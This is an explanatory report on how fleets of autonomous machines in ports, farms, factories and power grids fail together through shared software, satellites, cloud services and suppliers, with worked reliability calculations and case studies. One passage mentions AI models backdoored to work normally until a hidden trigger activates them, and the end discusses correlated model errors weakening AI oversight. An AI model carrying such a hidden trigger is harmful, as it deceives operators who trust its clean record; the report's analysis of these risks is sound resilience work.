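# Dependence on Autonomous Machines in Critical Infrastructure: Shared Failures, Attacks and Resilience

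## Autonomous machines in critical infrastructure and the ways they fail together

Critical infrastructure is the equipment, networks and facilities that a society needs for essential services such as electricity, drinking water, transport and food. Machines that sense, decide and act with little human help do a growing share of the work there. Driverless tractors carry containers across ports, robots weld and pack in factories, drones inspect power lines, and controllers on the electricity grid switch equipment on and off faster than any person could. Operators buy these machines to cut costs, work faster and keep staff out of dangerous places.

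Many of these machines run the same software, get their position from the same satellites, take updates through the same channel and rely on the same small team of people for help. A fault or intrusion at any of these shared points can stop hundreds of machines within minutes, and soon afterwards the services that rely on them.

### Which services count

A European Union directive of December 2022 defines an essential service as one that is crucial for vital functions of society, the economy, public health and safety, or the environment. Critical infrastructure is any asset, facility or network, or part of one, that such a service needs. Even a single controller in an electricity substation can therefore qualify if the supply fails without it.

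The directive covers eleven sectors: energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, public administration, space, and food. National governments had until 17 July 2026 to identify the most important operators in each. They have to consider how many people use the service, which other sectors rely on it, how severe and long an interruption would be, and whether alternatives exist. Some governments are late. *Denmark Misses a Security Deadline*, by the newsletter writer Teige (2026), reported that Denmark was still working on its list almost four months after the deadline.

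Manufacturing and defence fit this scheme awkwardly. The directive has no manufacturing sector and covers only some manufacturers, such as makers of medicines and large food producers. NIS2, the EU's separate cybersecurity law, does include manufacturing. *Cybersecurity of Critical Sectors*, a summary by the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists it under "other critical sectors". The directive leaves defence to national governments, but armed forces buy machines that depend on satellites, radio links and suppliers much as civilian ones do, so the same analysis applies to them.

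### Machines that act without approval

An autonomous physical system is a machine or controller that senses its surroundings and acts on the physical world without a person approving each action. The international standard *Robotics — Vocabulary* (ISO, 2021) bases the degree of autonomy on the quality of the machine's decisions and its independence from people.

*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses a finer scale for infrastructure, with four levels. In the first, a system runs with no routine human involvement. In the second, it runs by itself while a supervisor watches and can interrupt. In the third, it cannot take a high-impact step until somebody approves it. In the fourth, people set the goals and limits and the machine works within them. The distinction that matters here is between the second and third levels, because a machine that has to wait for approval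 every time is not autonomous in the sense above, however capable it is.

The definition includes some very simple devices. A protective relay opens a circuit when the voltage on a line stays above a limit for a set time. An engineer chooses the limit, and anyone can read the setting and predict what the relay will do. A driverless tractor has a harder task. It has to work out from camera and laser readings whether a dark patch ahead is a puddle or a hole, without a rule written for that patch.

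Nine security agencies from seven countries made much the same distinction in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA is the American cybersecurity and infrastructure agency, and operational technology means the computers and controllers that run physical equipment, as opposed to office systems. The agencies separate rule-based automation, which has run plants for decades, from machine learning, which learns its behaviour from data. They concentrate on machine learning because it is harder to keep safe and secure. A learned model can become less accurate as the plant around it changes, and staff may struggle to find out why it acted as it did.

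Simple and complex machines can both fail in unison, but the weakness is easier to find in simple ones. A thousand relays with the same setting will all trip at the same voltage, and automatic disconnections helped to spread the blackout that hit Spain and Portugal in April 2025. An engineer could find that weakness by reading a list of the settings. A thousand copies of one vision model are likely to misread the same odd scene in the same way, but no such list exists for them, so the weakness can stay hidden until the scene occurs. Sharma and Pursiainen argue that systems facing conditions for which they have no adequate rules may do nothing, repeat an earlier response or behave erratically. They draw on existing literature and ran no experiment of their own, but their argument is a reasonable account of why past good behaviour offers limited reassurance.

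### How many there are

The best data on autonomous machines come from factories. About five million industrial robots were at work worldwide in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, a trade body. That is 9% more than a year earlier and more than double the number seven years before. Factories installed more than 600,000 robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. ISO defines an industrial robot by its reprogrammable, jointed arm, so the total can include arms that repeat a taught movement all day without interpreting anything. The count also does not show how many of the robots share a controller or a software supplier, which would be the most useful figure for judging the risk that they fail together.

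The International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that 117,500 transport and logistics robots were sold in 2025, up 21%. The figure covers one year's sales rather than all robots in use, and it comes from a sample of 238 suppliers that the federation does not scale up to the whole industry. The release also reports that renting robots as a service has become the dominant business model in the United States. A warehouse that rents its robots probably relies on the supplier to keep them running, as do the supplier's other customers.

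Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) put the company's robotaxi fleet at 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, giving over 400,000 rides a week. About 70 remote assistance agents were on duty worldwide at any moment, or about one for every 43 cars. They respond when a car requests help, but they don't drive the cars or watch them continuously, and the car may reject their advice. This staffing level works as long as the cars don't all request help at once.

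Neither of the federation's releases gives a comparable figure for energy or defence. In energy, this is partly because ISO defines a robot as something that moves about or handles or positions things, so a count of robots would leave out a controller that balances load on a grid. Yet Sharma and Pursiainen give load balancing as a case for full automation, because people are physically too slow to do it. The more useful figure for a grid is how much generating capacity runs on identical settings. In defence, secrecy limits what is published. Even the EU's directive does not require governments to supply information that would harm their essential defence interests.

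### One cause, or a chain

*ISO 26262 Definitions*, from the engineering software company Ansys, lists two kinds of multiple failure defined in ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles. In a common-cause failure, two or more elements fail because of a single event or root cause. In a cascading failure, one element fails and makes others fail. The standard covers the parts of one vehicle system, but infrastructure needs the same distinction on a larger scale, where the elements may be whole fleets, companies or public services.

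In a hypothetical port, forty driverless tractors carry containers from the quay to the yard. Their supplier sends them all a new map that wrongly marks the main junction as closed, and every tractor halts. This is a common-cause failure, because the map stopped each tractor separately rather than one tractor stopping the next. The halt then sets off a cascade. The cranes still work, but within an hour they have no space left on the quay to put containers down. Two days later, the inland food depot has run out of stock and the shops it serves have bare shelves.

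On another day, one tractor's brakes seize in the only lane to the quay, and the other thirty-nine queue behind it. The port stops, although the waiting tractors have correct maps and working software. This failure is a cascade with no common cause beyond the broken tractor.

The two failures need mostly different remedies. If the supplier had sent the map to four tractors first, or if half the fleet had come from another supplier, the error would have stopped only some of the tractors. Neither precaution helps with the seized brakes, because a blocked lane stops tractors of any make. A second lane solves that problem but doesn't help with a bad map. Extra stock at the depot reduces the later effects of both failures, although it doesn't get the tractors moving again.

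The two kinds of failure can also make each other worse through the people who help the machines. If all forty halted tractors call for remote assistance and the two agents on duty need three minutes per call, the queue takes an hour to clear. If those agents also serve a second port, a tractor there with a good map and a simple question waits up to an hour too. At Waymo's ratio of cars to agents, if every car asked for help at once and each answer took one minute, the last car would wait about 43 minutes. Requests did pile up in December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco left the company's cars stopped in the streets.

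Outside the port, the chain runs through other organisations. Sharma and Pursiainen point to electricity and communications as the sectors where failures tend to escalate, because nearly all the others depend on them.

### What one machine's record leaves out

Buyers usually see reliability expressed as a figure for one machine. Suppose each of the port's tractors is out of action 1% of the time, or about 88 hours a year. In a fleet of forty, an average of 0.4 tractors would be down at any time. If the stoppages are independent, any two particular tractors are down together for about one hour in 10,000, and the stoppages hardly affect the port's work.

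Now suppose that half of each tractor's lost time comes from something all forty share, such as the map. Each tractor is still down 1% of the time. But the port now has no working tractors for about 44 hours a year, and the same two tractors are down together for about one hour in 200, fifty times as often as before. A supplier could truthfully advertise 99% availability in both cases.

Multiplying the separate failure probabilities gives the correct joint probability only when the failures are independent. *ISO 26262 Independence and Related Terms*, by the functional safety firm exida, explains that the standard defines dependent failures as those whose joint probability is not the simple product of the individual ones. The standard classes every dependent failure as either a cascading failure or a common-cause failure. A fleet operator has to look for both, and neither shows up in a single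 machine's average failure rate.

Shared software can still be a sensible choice. The channel that delivers a bad map to forty tractors also delivers the corrected one, and a supplier may well maintain one product better than five. Uniform fleets can have fewer stoppages overall but more severe ones.

### Accident and attack

The tractors would halt whether the bad map came from a clerk's error or an intruder. The EU's directive therefore requires governments to assess accidents and natural disasters together with terrorism and other hostile acts. CISA and its partner agencies distinguish safety, which concerns physical harm to people and property, from security, which concerns keeping information and systems confidential, intact and available.

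Sharma and Pursiainen classify weaknesses as internal to the machine, such as a worn sensor or a software defect, or external, such as fog or someone deliberately misleading the cameras. The two often combine, as when jamming blocks a satellite signal and the software has no other way to find the machine's position.

The distinction between accidents and attacks matters most for prediction. Past accident rates roughly predict future ones as long as the fleet stays much the same. An attacker, however, chooses when to strike and would sensibly target the shared map server rather than a single tractor. The attacker can also wait. Sharma and Pursiainen describe compromised models that work normally until a hidden trigger activates them, so even ten years of operating records without an incident would not reveal one.

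An attacker can close the port without making any machine dangerous. The tractors are designed to halt when in doubt, which engineers call a safe stop, and forty tractors halted this way still close the port. Recovery is also slower after an attack than after an accidental fault. The port can restore the old map in minutes, but it has to be sure the intruder has gone before trusting the update channel again.

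### Resilience

The European Union defines resilience with eight verbs, from "prevent" and "protect against" to "recover". Resilience is easier to measure under a shorter definition, as the ability to limit a loss of service, keep a minimum going and recover quickly. This definition leaves out prevention because it covers what happens after prevention has failed. Sharma and Pursiainen describe a similar shift in infrastructure policy generally, from guarding against every risk to absorbing shocks and recovering from them.

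If the port has prepared nothing and needs a day to fix the map, Monday's failure stops all container movement for 24 hours and leaves the port 2,880 containers behind. If it keeps ten ordinary tractors and people to drive them, it still handles 30 containers an hour, and the backlog is 2,160. If its engineers can also restore the old map within eight hours, the backlog drops to 720. If the supplier had first sent the new map to only four tractors, the port would have moved 12 fewer containers an hour and been 96 behind after eight hours, without using the hand-driven tractors.

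On these figures, the staged update is clearly worthwhile as protection against a bad map, but it doesn't help when the satellite signal fails or the remote staff lose their connection. The port then has only its ten ordinary tractors, which need ten people who can still drive them. CISA and its partners list the loss of such skills among the risks of relying on AI.

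## Working out how much a service depends on its machines

Keeping ten spare tractors and people to drive them costs a port money every year, even when nothing goes wrong. Whether they are worth paying for depends on what the port would lose without them, so the first step is to measure how much its service depends on its autonomous machines. Three figures describe most of that dependence: the share of output that stops without the machines, the time until people or other equipment can take over, and the stock or slack that covers the gap.

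Analysts already ask similar questions about electricity and water. Petit and Phillips, in *Critical Infrastructure Dependencies*, rate a resource by how long a facility can go without it before the effects become severe, and by the percentage of the facility's operations that would continue with and without a backup. They also check whether a rule would force the facility to shut. For example, a fire code may require everyone to leave a building that has lost its water, even though every machine inside still works. Such answers can be collected on a large scale. Argonne National Laboratory's *Onsite and Electric Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities* draws on 3,174 facility surveys that an American government programme carried out between 2011 and 2014.

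The share of output that stops when the machines fail often differs from the share of the work they do, so it is easy to get wrong. Less output stops if people can drive the vehicles by hand, and more stops if staffed cranes have to wait for driverless vehicles. An operator should ask how much would leave the gate on a day when the machines stayed off.

### Five days at an invented port

A hypothetical port, larger than the one with forty tractors, moves 10,000 containers a day, 7,000 on driverless vehicles and 3,000 on trucks with drivers. The driverless vehicles stop for five days. From the second day, extra drivers move 2,000 of the 7,000 containers a day that those vehicles would have carried.

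| Day | Containers moved | Shortfall that day | Shortfall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 12,000 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 17,000 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 22,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 27,000 |

The port falls 27,000 moves behind. Together, its customers hold 15,000 containers' worth of stock, which runs out on the afternoon of day three. Some will run out sooner, because a shop with two weeks' supply won't share it with a competitor that has none.

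Engineers draw such an event as a resilience curve, a graph of the service level over time. The line drops when the machines stop, climbs as replacements arrive and returns to normal. The total loss is the area between the line and the normal level, which is the integral of Q₀ − Q(t) from the moment service drops to the moment it recovers, where Q₀ is normal service and Q(t) is the service at time t. *Unraveling Fundamental Properties of Power System Resilience Curves using Unsupervised Machine Learning* (2023) traces the idea to Bruneau and colleagues, who treated the loss as a triangle in 2003. The paper also reports that few curves from real events are available, because quantitative studies usually rely on simulated ones.

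Q should measure the service rather than the equipment. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) makes this change to Bruneau's measure. If Q measured working vehicles at this port, it would be zero for all five days and give a loss of 35,000 containers, which would leave out the 8,000 that the extra drivers moved.

Some analysts prefer a ratio, the actual area under the curve divided by the expected area, which *Resilience Analysis Through Automated Stage Identification and Quantitative Assessment* (2026) includes among its metrics. For the same event, the port scores 46% over the five days but 91% over a month, so comparing two ports this way requires using the same period for both. The number of lost moves is the same over either period.

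The area can be the same for very different events. If the port had stopped completely for 2.7 days, it would also have lost 27,000 moves, but its customers would have run out of stock at midday on day two. *Do we practice what we preach?* (2024) makes the broader point that a curve records the outcome of a single event. It is safer to draw several curves, for different causes and lengths of stoppage, and to note on each when the stock runs out.

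A port can also catch up afterwards. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) cites a study of heating systems whose curves might rebound before they settle. If this port can handle 11,000 containers a day once the vehicles return, it will clear the backlog in 27 days. That may undo most of the damage for steel, but fruit will have rotted by then.

The operator can use these figures to work out how many moves each remedy would save. Calling the extra drivers in on day one saves 2,000 moves, and getting the vehicles back a day sooner saves 5,000. Doubling the number of moves the drivers restore each day to 4,000 saves 8,000, although the stock still runs out on day four. To keep customers supplied for all five days, the drivers would have to restore 5,000 moves a day from day two.

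### The inputs that fleets share

These figures show how bad a stoppage would be, but not what might cause it or what else would stop at the same time. To work that out, the operator lists what each fleet needs from outside. Nine inputs cover most cases: power, positioning, communications, cloud services, remote staff, the update channel, the AI model, components, and spare parts.

Each entry should name the supplier and, where it makes sense, state how long the fleet can keep working without that supplier. The table below does this for four invented fleets at the port and its inland depot.

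| Shared input | Port vehicles | Yard cranes | Depot robots | Inspection drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Substation 1, 8 hours | Substation 1, none | Substation 2, 6 hours | Substation 1, 1 hour |
| Positioning | GPS with radio correction, none | Sensors on the rails | Markers on the floor | GPS, none |
| Communications | Mobile network A, none | Port fibre, none | Depot Wi-Fi, none | Mobile network A, none |
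| Cloud | Provider X, 1 hour | Provider X, 24 hours | Provider X, 4 hours | Provider X, 8 hours |
| Remote staff | Maker P, none | Port control room, none | Maker P, 2 hours | Port control room, none |
| Update channel | Maker P, 30 days | Maker Q, 90 days | Maker P, 30 days | Maker R, 30 days |
| AI model | Maker P | No learned model | Maker P | Maker R |
| Components | Scanner S | Motor drive T | Scanner S | Camera U |
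| Spare parts | Maker P, 10 days | Maker Q, 60 days | Maker P, 10 days | Maker R, 20 days |

The AI model and the components have no times listed because the danger with them is a defect that every copy shares, not an interruption in supply.

Reading along each row shows which suppliers the fleets share. All four use cloud provider X. Going by the times listed, a cloud outage of half an hour would stop none of them, while one of fourteen hours would stop the vehicles, robots and drones but not the cranes. Mobile network A serves only two fleets, but a short outage there would be more serious than a short cloud outage, because one of those fleets carries 7,000 containers a day and stops as soon as it loses signal. Reading down the columns shows that maker P supplies both the vehicles and the robots with their model, updates, remote help and spare parts, so its bankruptcy would leave both fleets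 without support.

A service that loses an input may keep running but lose control of its machines. Evans, Petit and Joyce (2015) include a definition of information dependence whose example is the system that monitors and controls an electricity grid. Losing that system doesn't by itself shut down the grid. The table should record such cases, because the machines keep running with nobody able to correct them.

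The table also needs to include backups. Petit and Phillips describe a region that loses power, where many facilities have the same plan: a generator with three or four days of fuel and an agreement for priority refuelling. On the fourth day, they all need the same fuel trucks. Location can also link fleets that have no supplier in common, since their control rooms may be on the same flood plain.

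### Tractors in May 2024

Satellite positioning relies on radio signals that cross the ionosphere, a layer of electrically charged air high above the ground. On 10 May 2024, in the middle of the corn-planting season in the American Midwest, the strongest solar storm in two decades made that layer uneven and distorted the signals. A Boston University team measured the errors with almost 100 fixed receivers, so any apparent movement was an error. Live Science's *May 2024 solar storm cost $500 million in damages to farmers* (2025) reports that positions were off by up to 70 metres in central states, that the worst disruption lasted about six hours, and that conditions stayed unsettled for up to two days. In FOX Weather's *Extreme solar storms took tractors in circles while farmers were planting crops*, a forecaster named Dahl recalled hearing from North Dakota farmers whose tractors were off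 by ten feet.

*Impact of the Gannon Storm on corn production across the Midwestern USA* (Griffin, Knipp and colleagues, 2025) gives the best account of the losses. Automated guidance steered the equipment on 72% of US planted acreage, but the storm stopped a smaller share of planting. Some farmers carried on and accepted crooked rows. Others waited, because the system that shuts off individual rows to avoid wasting seed cannot work without a position. Michelle O'Connor, a Minnesota corn farmer, told MPR News that her machine had no switch for manual planting (*Gannon solar storm cost corn growers a billion dollars*, 2026).

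Griffin and colleagues explain why switching the guidance off doesn't restore the old way of working. Planters once carried physical markers to show the driver where the next pass should go. Guidance made the markers unnecessary, so farmers bought wider machines, up to 120 feet across, which a person can hardly steer in parallel lines unaided. An earlier estimate of the cost of an outage assumed that farms would lose only what they had gained by adopting guidance. Griffin and colleagues now reject that method because a farm that has reorganized around the technology can lose more than it first gained.

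Their calculation for a typical Illinois farm shows how much spare planting time matters. A 40-foot planter covers 21.2 acres an hour, and farmers reported about four hours of poor signal, so the farm plants 84.8 acres late. If it catches up the following week, it loses 689 bushels, or about $2,750 at $4 a bushel. If it doesn't plant those acres until the end of May, the loss reaches about $16,500 because the yield penalty is far larger. A wet spring had already used up the spare days, which makes the higher figures more plausible than in a normal year. But they are still model estimates, and by 26 May planting had caught up with its usual pace.

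The estimate across twelve states ranges from $70 million to $1.7 billion, a 24-fold difference that comes from three unknowns. The length of the planting delay accounts for a factor of six, the number of vulnerable farms for a factor of three, and the size of the planter for a factor of about 1.3. The number of vulnerable farms is uncertain only because of missing records. Receivers rely on a second signal to correct the satellites' errors, and farms with a single radio base station or the free government correction service reportedly fared worse than those with paid satellite corrections or a network of stations. Nobody knew how many farms used each source, so Griffin and colleagues assumed that between 25% and 75% were vulnerable. An entry of "GPS" in the positioning row would not have shown which correction source a farm used.

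Press reports usually give a single figure from this range. MPR News quotes an average of $17,000 per affected farm, which is close to the model's worst case for Illinois, while the worst case for North Dakota is about $10,500. Even $1.7 billion is modest relative to the country's corn supply, so a farm can depend heavily on the signal even though the food supply can do without it for an afternoon. That sum comes to fewer than five bushels for each acre planted nationwide, when an Illinois acre typically yields 203.

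The previous storm of this size came in 2003, when fewer than 10% of industrial farm machines used GPS, so farming's growing dependence on it went untested for two decades. Forecasters warned airlines and power companies in 2024 but did not know that farmers needed warning too, MPR News found, and there have been no widespread upgrades since.

*GPS Glitched Across The US by as Much as 33 Feet* (Starr, 2026) describes another solar storm, in November 2025, that disrupted GPS almost from coast to coast, with errors above 10 metres in some regions. The underlying study lists no specific accidents, according to TechRadar's *Researchers report on a solar storm that caused a GPS glitch* (2026), but the researchers warned that the damage could have been much worse in the main farming season. Dependence on the same input can change from month to month, so a seasonal business should measure it at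 its busiest.

### Factories and the outages of October 2025

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, had an outage in northern Virginia, one of its main regions, on 19 and 20 October 2025. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* dates it from 11:48 p.m. Pacific time to 2:20 p.m. the next day, with three separate periods of trouble. The first was a fault in DynamoDB, a database service. InfoQ (2025) reports that a hidden defect in the software that automatically manages DynamoDB's internet addresses left other programs unable to find the database. Customers also had trouble starting new servers in the region, so any recovery plan that relied on new servers there would have failed along with the service it was meant to restore.

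A week earlier, a software fault at a supplier had cut off broadband and mobile service for hundreds of thousands of Vodafone customers in Britain. RCR Wireless, a telecoms news site, presents the two outages as a warning to factories, but it lists only banks, apps and phone users as affected and doesn't name a factory that stopped. Plants often run their machines from computers on site, which may have protected them, though a plant that lost a shift would have little reason to announce it. The British banks Lloyds and Halifax are a more useful example, because a fault in Virginia took them down through their suppliers' cloud services. An operator filling in the table therefore has to ask each supplier what it relies on.

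Suppliers' availability figures are a poor guide to such days. A promise of 99.99% allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year, but the first period of trouble at AWS lasted 172 minutes, more than three years' allowance. Problems with physical parts affected factories more clearly that month. RCR Wireless reports that a dispute over the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia, unrelated to the cloud or the mobile network, disrupted production schedules at BMW and Volkswagen.

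### Setting the benefit against the risk

Human workers can also become unavailable at the same time. A strike can stop every driver at a port on the same morning, and an epidemic can keep a large part of the workforce at home for weeks. Suppose the invented port had no driverless vehicles, and illness kept one driver in five away for two weeks. It would lose 2,000 moves a day, or 28,000 in all, slightly more than the driverless port lost in its five-day stoppage. Its customers' stock would last until day eight, giving them more time to find other routes.

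The driverless port would lose only 8,400 moves in the same epidemic, because drivers handle 3,000 of its containers. With these numbers, automation reduces the total loss only if such epidemics happen at least 1.4 times as often as five-day vehicle stoppages. A strike complicates the calculation because it may also remove the drivers the port planned to fall back on.

Electricity networks provide measurements of how much automation shortens power cuts. When a tree falls on a line, an automatic system locates the fault, opens the switches on either side of it and feeds the remaining customers from a neighbouring line. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Fault Location, Isolation, and Service Restoration Technologies Reduce Outage Impact and Duration* (2014) covers 266 such operations at five utilities over a year. On average, they cut the minutes customers spent without power by up to 51%, compared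 with estimated outage time without automation.

Some of the systems acted alone, and others waited for a control-room operator to approve each step. The fully automatic systems cut the number of customers interrupted by 55%, compared with 35% for those that needed approval. Part of that gap arises because utilities count only interruptions longer than five minutes, and automatic switching takes under a minute while approval can take five or more. The reductions in minutes without power were much closer, at 53% and 47%. A utility can keep operator approval if it accepts a few extra minutes without power.

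The clearest before-and-after record comes from Chattanooga, Tennessee, where the power company EPB installed 1,200 automatic switches. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ICE Calculator Case Study Overview* (2015), the average customer lost power for 112 minutes a year before the installation and 61.8 minutes a year after it. The remaining outages were longer on average, at 89.6 minutes instead of 78.9, because the switches had dealt with the ones that were easy to fix.

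The same study estimates that the switches spared 41,000 customers an average wait of 16.8 hours after a storm in July 2012. That number is too high because it is the time when the last circuit would come back, calculated by multiplying 56 damaged circuits by three hours' work each and dividing by ten crews. Crews would have restored the other circuits earlier, so the average wait would have been nearer ten hours.

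Chattanooga's gain came from fewer interruptions, which fell from 1.42 to 0.69 per customer a year. By contrast, economists with no stake in the equipment found that the spread of digital electricity meters in Texas shortened power cuts but did not make them less frequent (Meeks, Pless and Wang, 2023, *Can Digitalization Improve Public Services?*).

Simpler equipment can also reduce outages substantially. Tajmajer and Shah (2026), in *Asset-Normalized Distribution Reliability Budget Optimization Using Historical Outage Benefits and Work-Type Learning*, compared outages before and after thousands of projects at Eversource, the utility that employs them. Customers' minutes without power fell by 53% after main lines were divided into sections that can be isolated, by 32% after the installation of small automatic devices that interrupt a line briefly and then restore it, and by 84% after individual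 transformers were fitted with fuses. These figures don't rank the measures, because each was used in different places with different problems, and Tajmajer and Shah acknowledge that their method doesn't isolate cause and effect. But fuses have no software, so they can't all fail from the same software fault, and an automatic system should be judged by how much it adds to what simple equipment could do.

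The Chattanooga figures allow a rough break-even estimate. The switches save each customer about 50 minutes of outage a year under normal conditions. If a fault in their shared software blacked out the whole city for eight hours, each customer would lose 480 minutes, almost ten years of savings. The switches therefore reduce total outage time as long as such a blackout happens less than about once a decade. If crews could restore power by hand within two hours, the switches would break even with one blackout about every two and a half years.

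## Estimating how many machines will fail at once

The break-even figure for Chattanooga's switches depended on a guess about how often one software fault would black out the whole city. Any comparison of what automation saves and what it risks needs an estimate of how often machines will fail together, which cannot be worked out from the failure rate of a single machine.

Multiplying the rate by itself doesn't work either, as the example of the port's forty tractors showed. The probability that two machines are both down is the probability that the first is down times the probability that the second is down *given that* the first is. If a bad update stopped the first, the second can be far more likely than usual to be down.

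### The beta factor

Reliability engineers deal with this by splitting each machine's failures into two parts. A share β comes from causes that hit every machine in the group, and the rest comes from causes that hit only one. If each machine is unavailable for a fraction U of the time, the whole group is down together for a fraction βU. PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a manual page for reliability software, presents this as the most basic common-cause model, in which every machine in the group fails when the common cause occurs.

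If each of 1,000 delivery robots is unavailable 1% of the time, each is down for 87.6 of the year's 8,760 hours. With β = 0.05, all 1,000 are down at once for 5% of that time, or about 4.4 hours a year. An average of about 9.5 robots are down during the rest of the year, and the average over the whole year is 10.

The average would also be 10 if the robots failed independently, but the chance of finding all 1,000 down would be 0.01 to the power of 1,000, which is a decimal point followed by 1,999 zeros and a one. Thirty or more robots would be down together for only about six seconds a year.

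The error grows with the number of machines that have to fail:

| Machines all down together | By multiplication | With β = 0.05 | Multiplication is too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 |

A plant gains almost nothing by buying a third and then a fourth identical controller as backup. A common cause can disable every copy, so the chance that all of them fail together never drops below 1 in 2,000. PTC's version of the model also leaves out unrelated breakdowns that overlap. This omission matters little with three pumps, but a fleet of 1,000 machines has about ten broken at any time.

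The 4.4 hours are an average, and few years will come close to it. They could come from one 44-hour stoppage a decade. A fleet with that risk has a 61% chance of going five years without a stoppage, so five years without one are only weak evidence of a lower risk. Adding robots doesn't provide this evidence any faster, because a year of operation gives 1,000 robot-years of data on individual breakdowns but only one fleet-year on joint failures. After T years with no event, a common statistical rule gives a 95% upper confidence limit of 3/T events a year, so three years without a stoppage exclude only rates above one a year.

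### Where β comes from

Nuclear power has the longest record. According to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), staff at Idaho National Laboratory search the failure reports that American plants file for events in which a shared cause disabled several components, and code those events into a database. Analysts then estimate the parameters from these events.

The oil industry took this up later. A Norwegian research project reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six petroleum facilities and found higher β values than those in many existing sources. *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015) gives the project's values and checklists for each type of equipment. Engineers without operating data can use the scoring scheme in the international standard IEC 61508, which gives β values between 0.5% and 10% based on how well the units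 are separated, how much they differ and who maintains them.

These numbers may not apply to a robot fleet. They mostly describe small groups of redundant sensors, valves and pumps whose hardware differs slightly from unit to unit. A thousand robots on one software version have exactly the same software defects, so the numbers may be too low for them. The β model can also overestimate failures, because it assumes that a shared cause disables every unit, and many causes that reach a large fleet disable only part of it. The alpha-factor model allows for this by recording what fraction of past failure events disabled one component, two, three and so on. It works well for a group of four, but a group of 1,000 would need 1,000 fractions, and no fleet has the data to estimate them.

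β is also a ratio, which makes it easy to misread. Suppose the robots' maker halves the individual breakdowns and leaves its cloud service alone. β almost doubles, from 5% to 9.5%, although the fleet still stops for the same 4.4 hours a year. The hours are the safer thing to estimate.

The estimate also depends on which machines are counted as one group. The NRC groups components that are similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment, and so likely to fail from the same cause. Vehicles from two makers that share a mobile network are one group for a network fault but two for a software fault. So an operator does better to guess separately, for each shared input, how often it will fail, how much of the fleet it will stop and for how long. The figures below are invented for the same 1,000 robots and count only the time after the robots' own reserves have run out.

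| Cause | How often | Share of fleet | Hours each time | Whole-fleet hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long cloud outage | Once in 5 years | All | 10 | 2.0 |
| Bad update | Once in 10 years | All | 12 | 1.2 |
| Mobile network fault | Once in 2 years | A quarter | 4 | 0.5 |
| Flood at one depot | Once in 20 years | A tenth | 120 | 0.6 |

The total is 4.3 hours, equivalent to a β of about 5%. The whole fleet stops for only 3.2 of those hours, in events that happen about once every three years. If long cloud outages happen every two years instead of every five, β rises to about 8%. The estimate is therefore a range, and unlike a β copied from a handbook, the table shows which guess the range comes from.

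### Different programs, the same mistakes

Running different software on each machine should make shared failures less likely. The best-known test of how much it helps is John Knight and Nancy Leveson's 1986 paper, *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, working separately, each wrote a program from the same specification. Each program read simulated radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After every program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on a million randomly generated inputs and checked the answers against a reference program.

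Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if each program had failed independently at its own rate. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

The extra programs still reduced errors. The published counts imply that a majority vote among three programs picked at random would have been wrong on about 37 inputs in a million, compared with about 700 for a single program. The vote would have failed roughly 19 times less often than one program, but more than 30 times as often as the rate of about one in a million expected if the programs failed independently.

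Advocates of the multiple-version method objected that the programmers were students and that a professional process would have caught more of the faults. That is a fair reason not to use the exact figures, but a weaker reason to assume by default that versions fail independently, since nobody had shown that the faults professionals missed would be scattered at random. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson reported in 1990 that some programmers had made the same logical mistake, and that in other cases different mistakes caused failures on the same awkward inputs.

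Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already explained, in a 1985 paper, why this should happen. For each input x, let θ(x) be the probability that a program written by a randomly chosen team fails on it. The chance that one program fails on a random input is the average of θ, written E[θ]. Suppose two teams work entirely separately, so that on any given input their failures are independent. The chance that both fail on that input is then θ(x)², and over all inputs it is

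E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The first term is the result of multiplying the failure probabilities. The second is the variance of θ, which measures how much difficulty varies from input to input and can't be negative. Multiplication alone is correct only if every input is equally hard. Using separate teams doesn't remove the second term, because it comes from the problem and not from anything the teams share.

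The same algebra works with weather in place of inputs. Suppose heavy snow covers a city 1% of the time and stops half of the delivery robots, while in other conditions about 0.5% are down. The average is still 10 robots in 1,000, but two particular robots are down together about 25 times as often as multiplication suggests. Three fleets with the same average can therefore behave very differently:

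| Fleet of 1,000 | Average number down | Time with 400 or more down |
|---|---|---|
| Independent failures | 10 | Practically never |
| Shared fault, β = 0.05 | 10 | 4.4 hours a year, with all 1,000 down |
| Snow stops half | 10 | About 88 hours a year, with some 500 down |

### Do AI models fail alike?

Rival AI developers train on overlapping data, so their models may share weaknesses even when they share no code. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the wrong answers to a four-option question would agree a third of the time. Models with the same maker or architecture made more similar errors, but the larger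 and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their makers and architectures differed.

Two accurate models will often agree because both are right, which can make them look more alike than they are. Goel, Strüber, Auzina and colleagues (2025) corrected for this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* and found that models' mistakes still grew more similar as the models became more capable.

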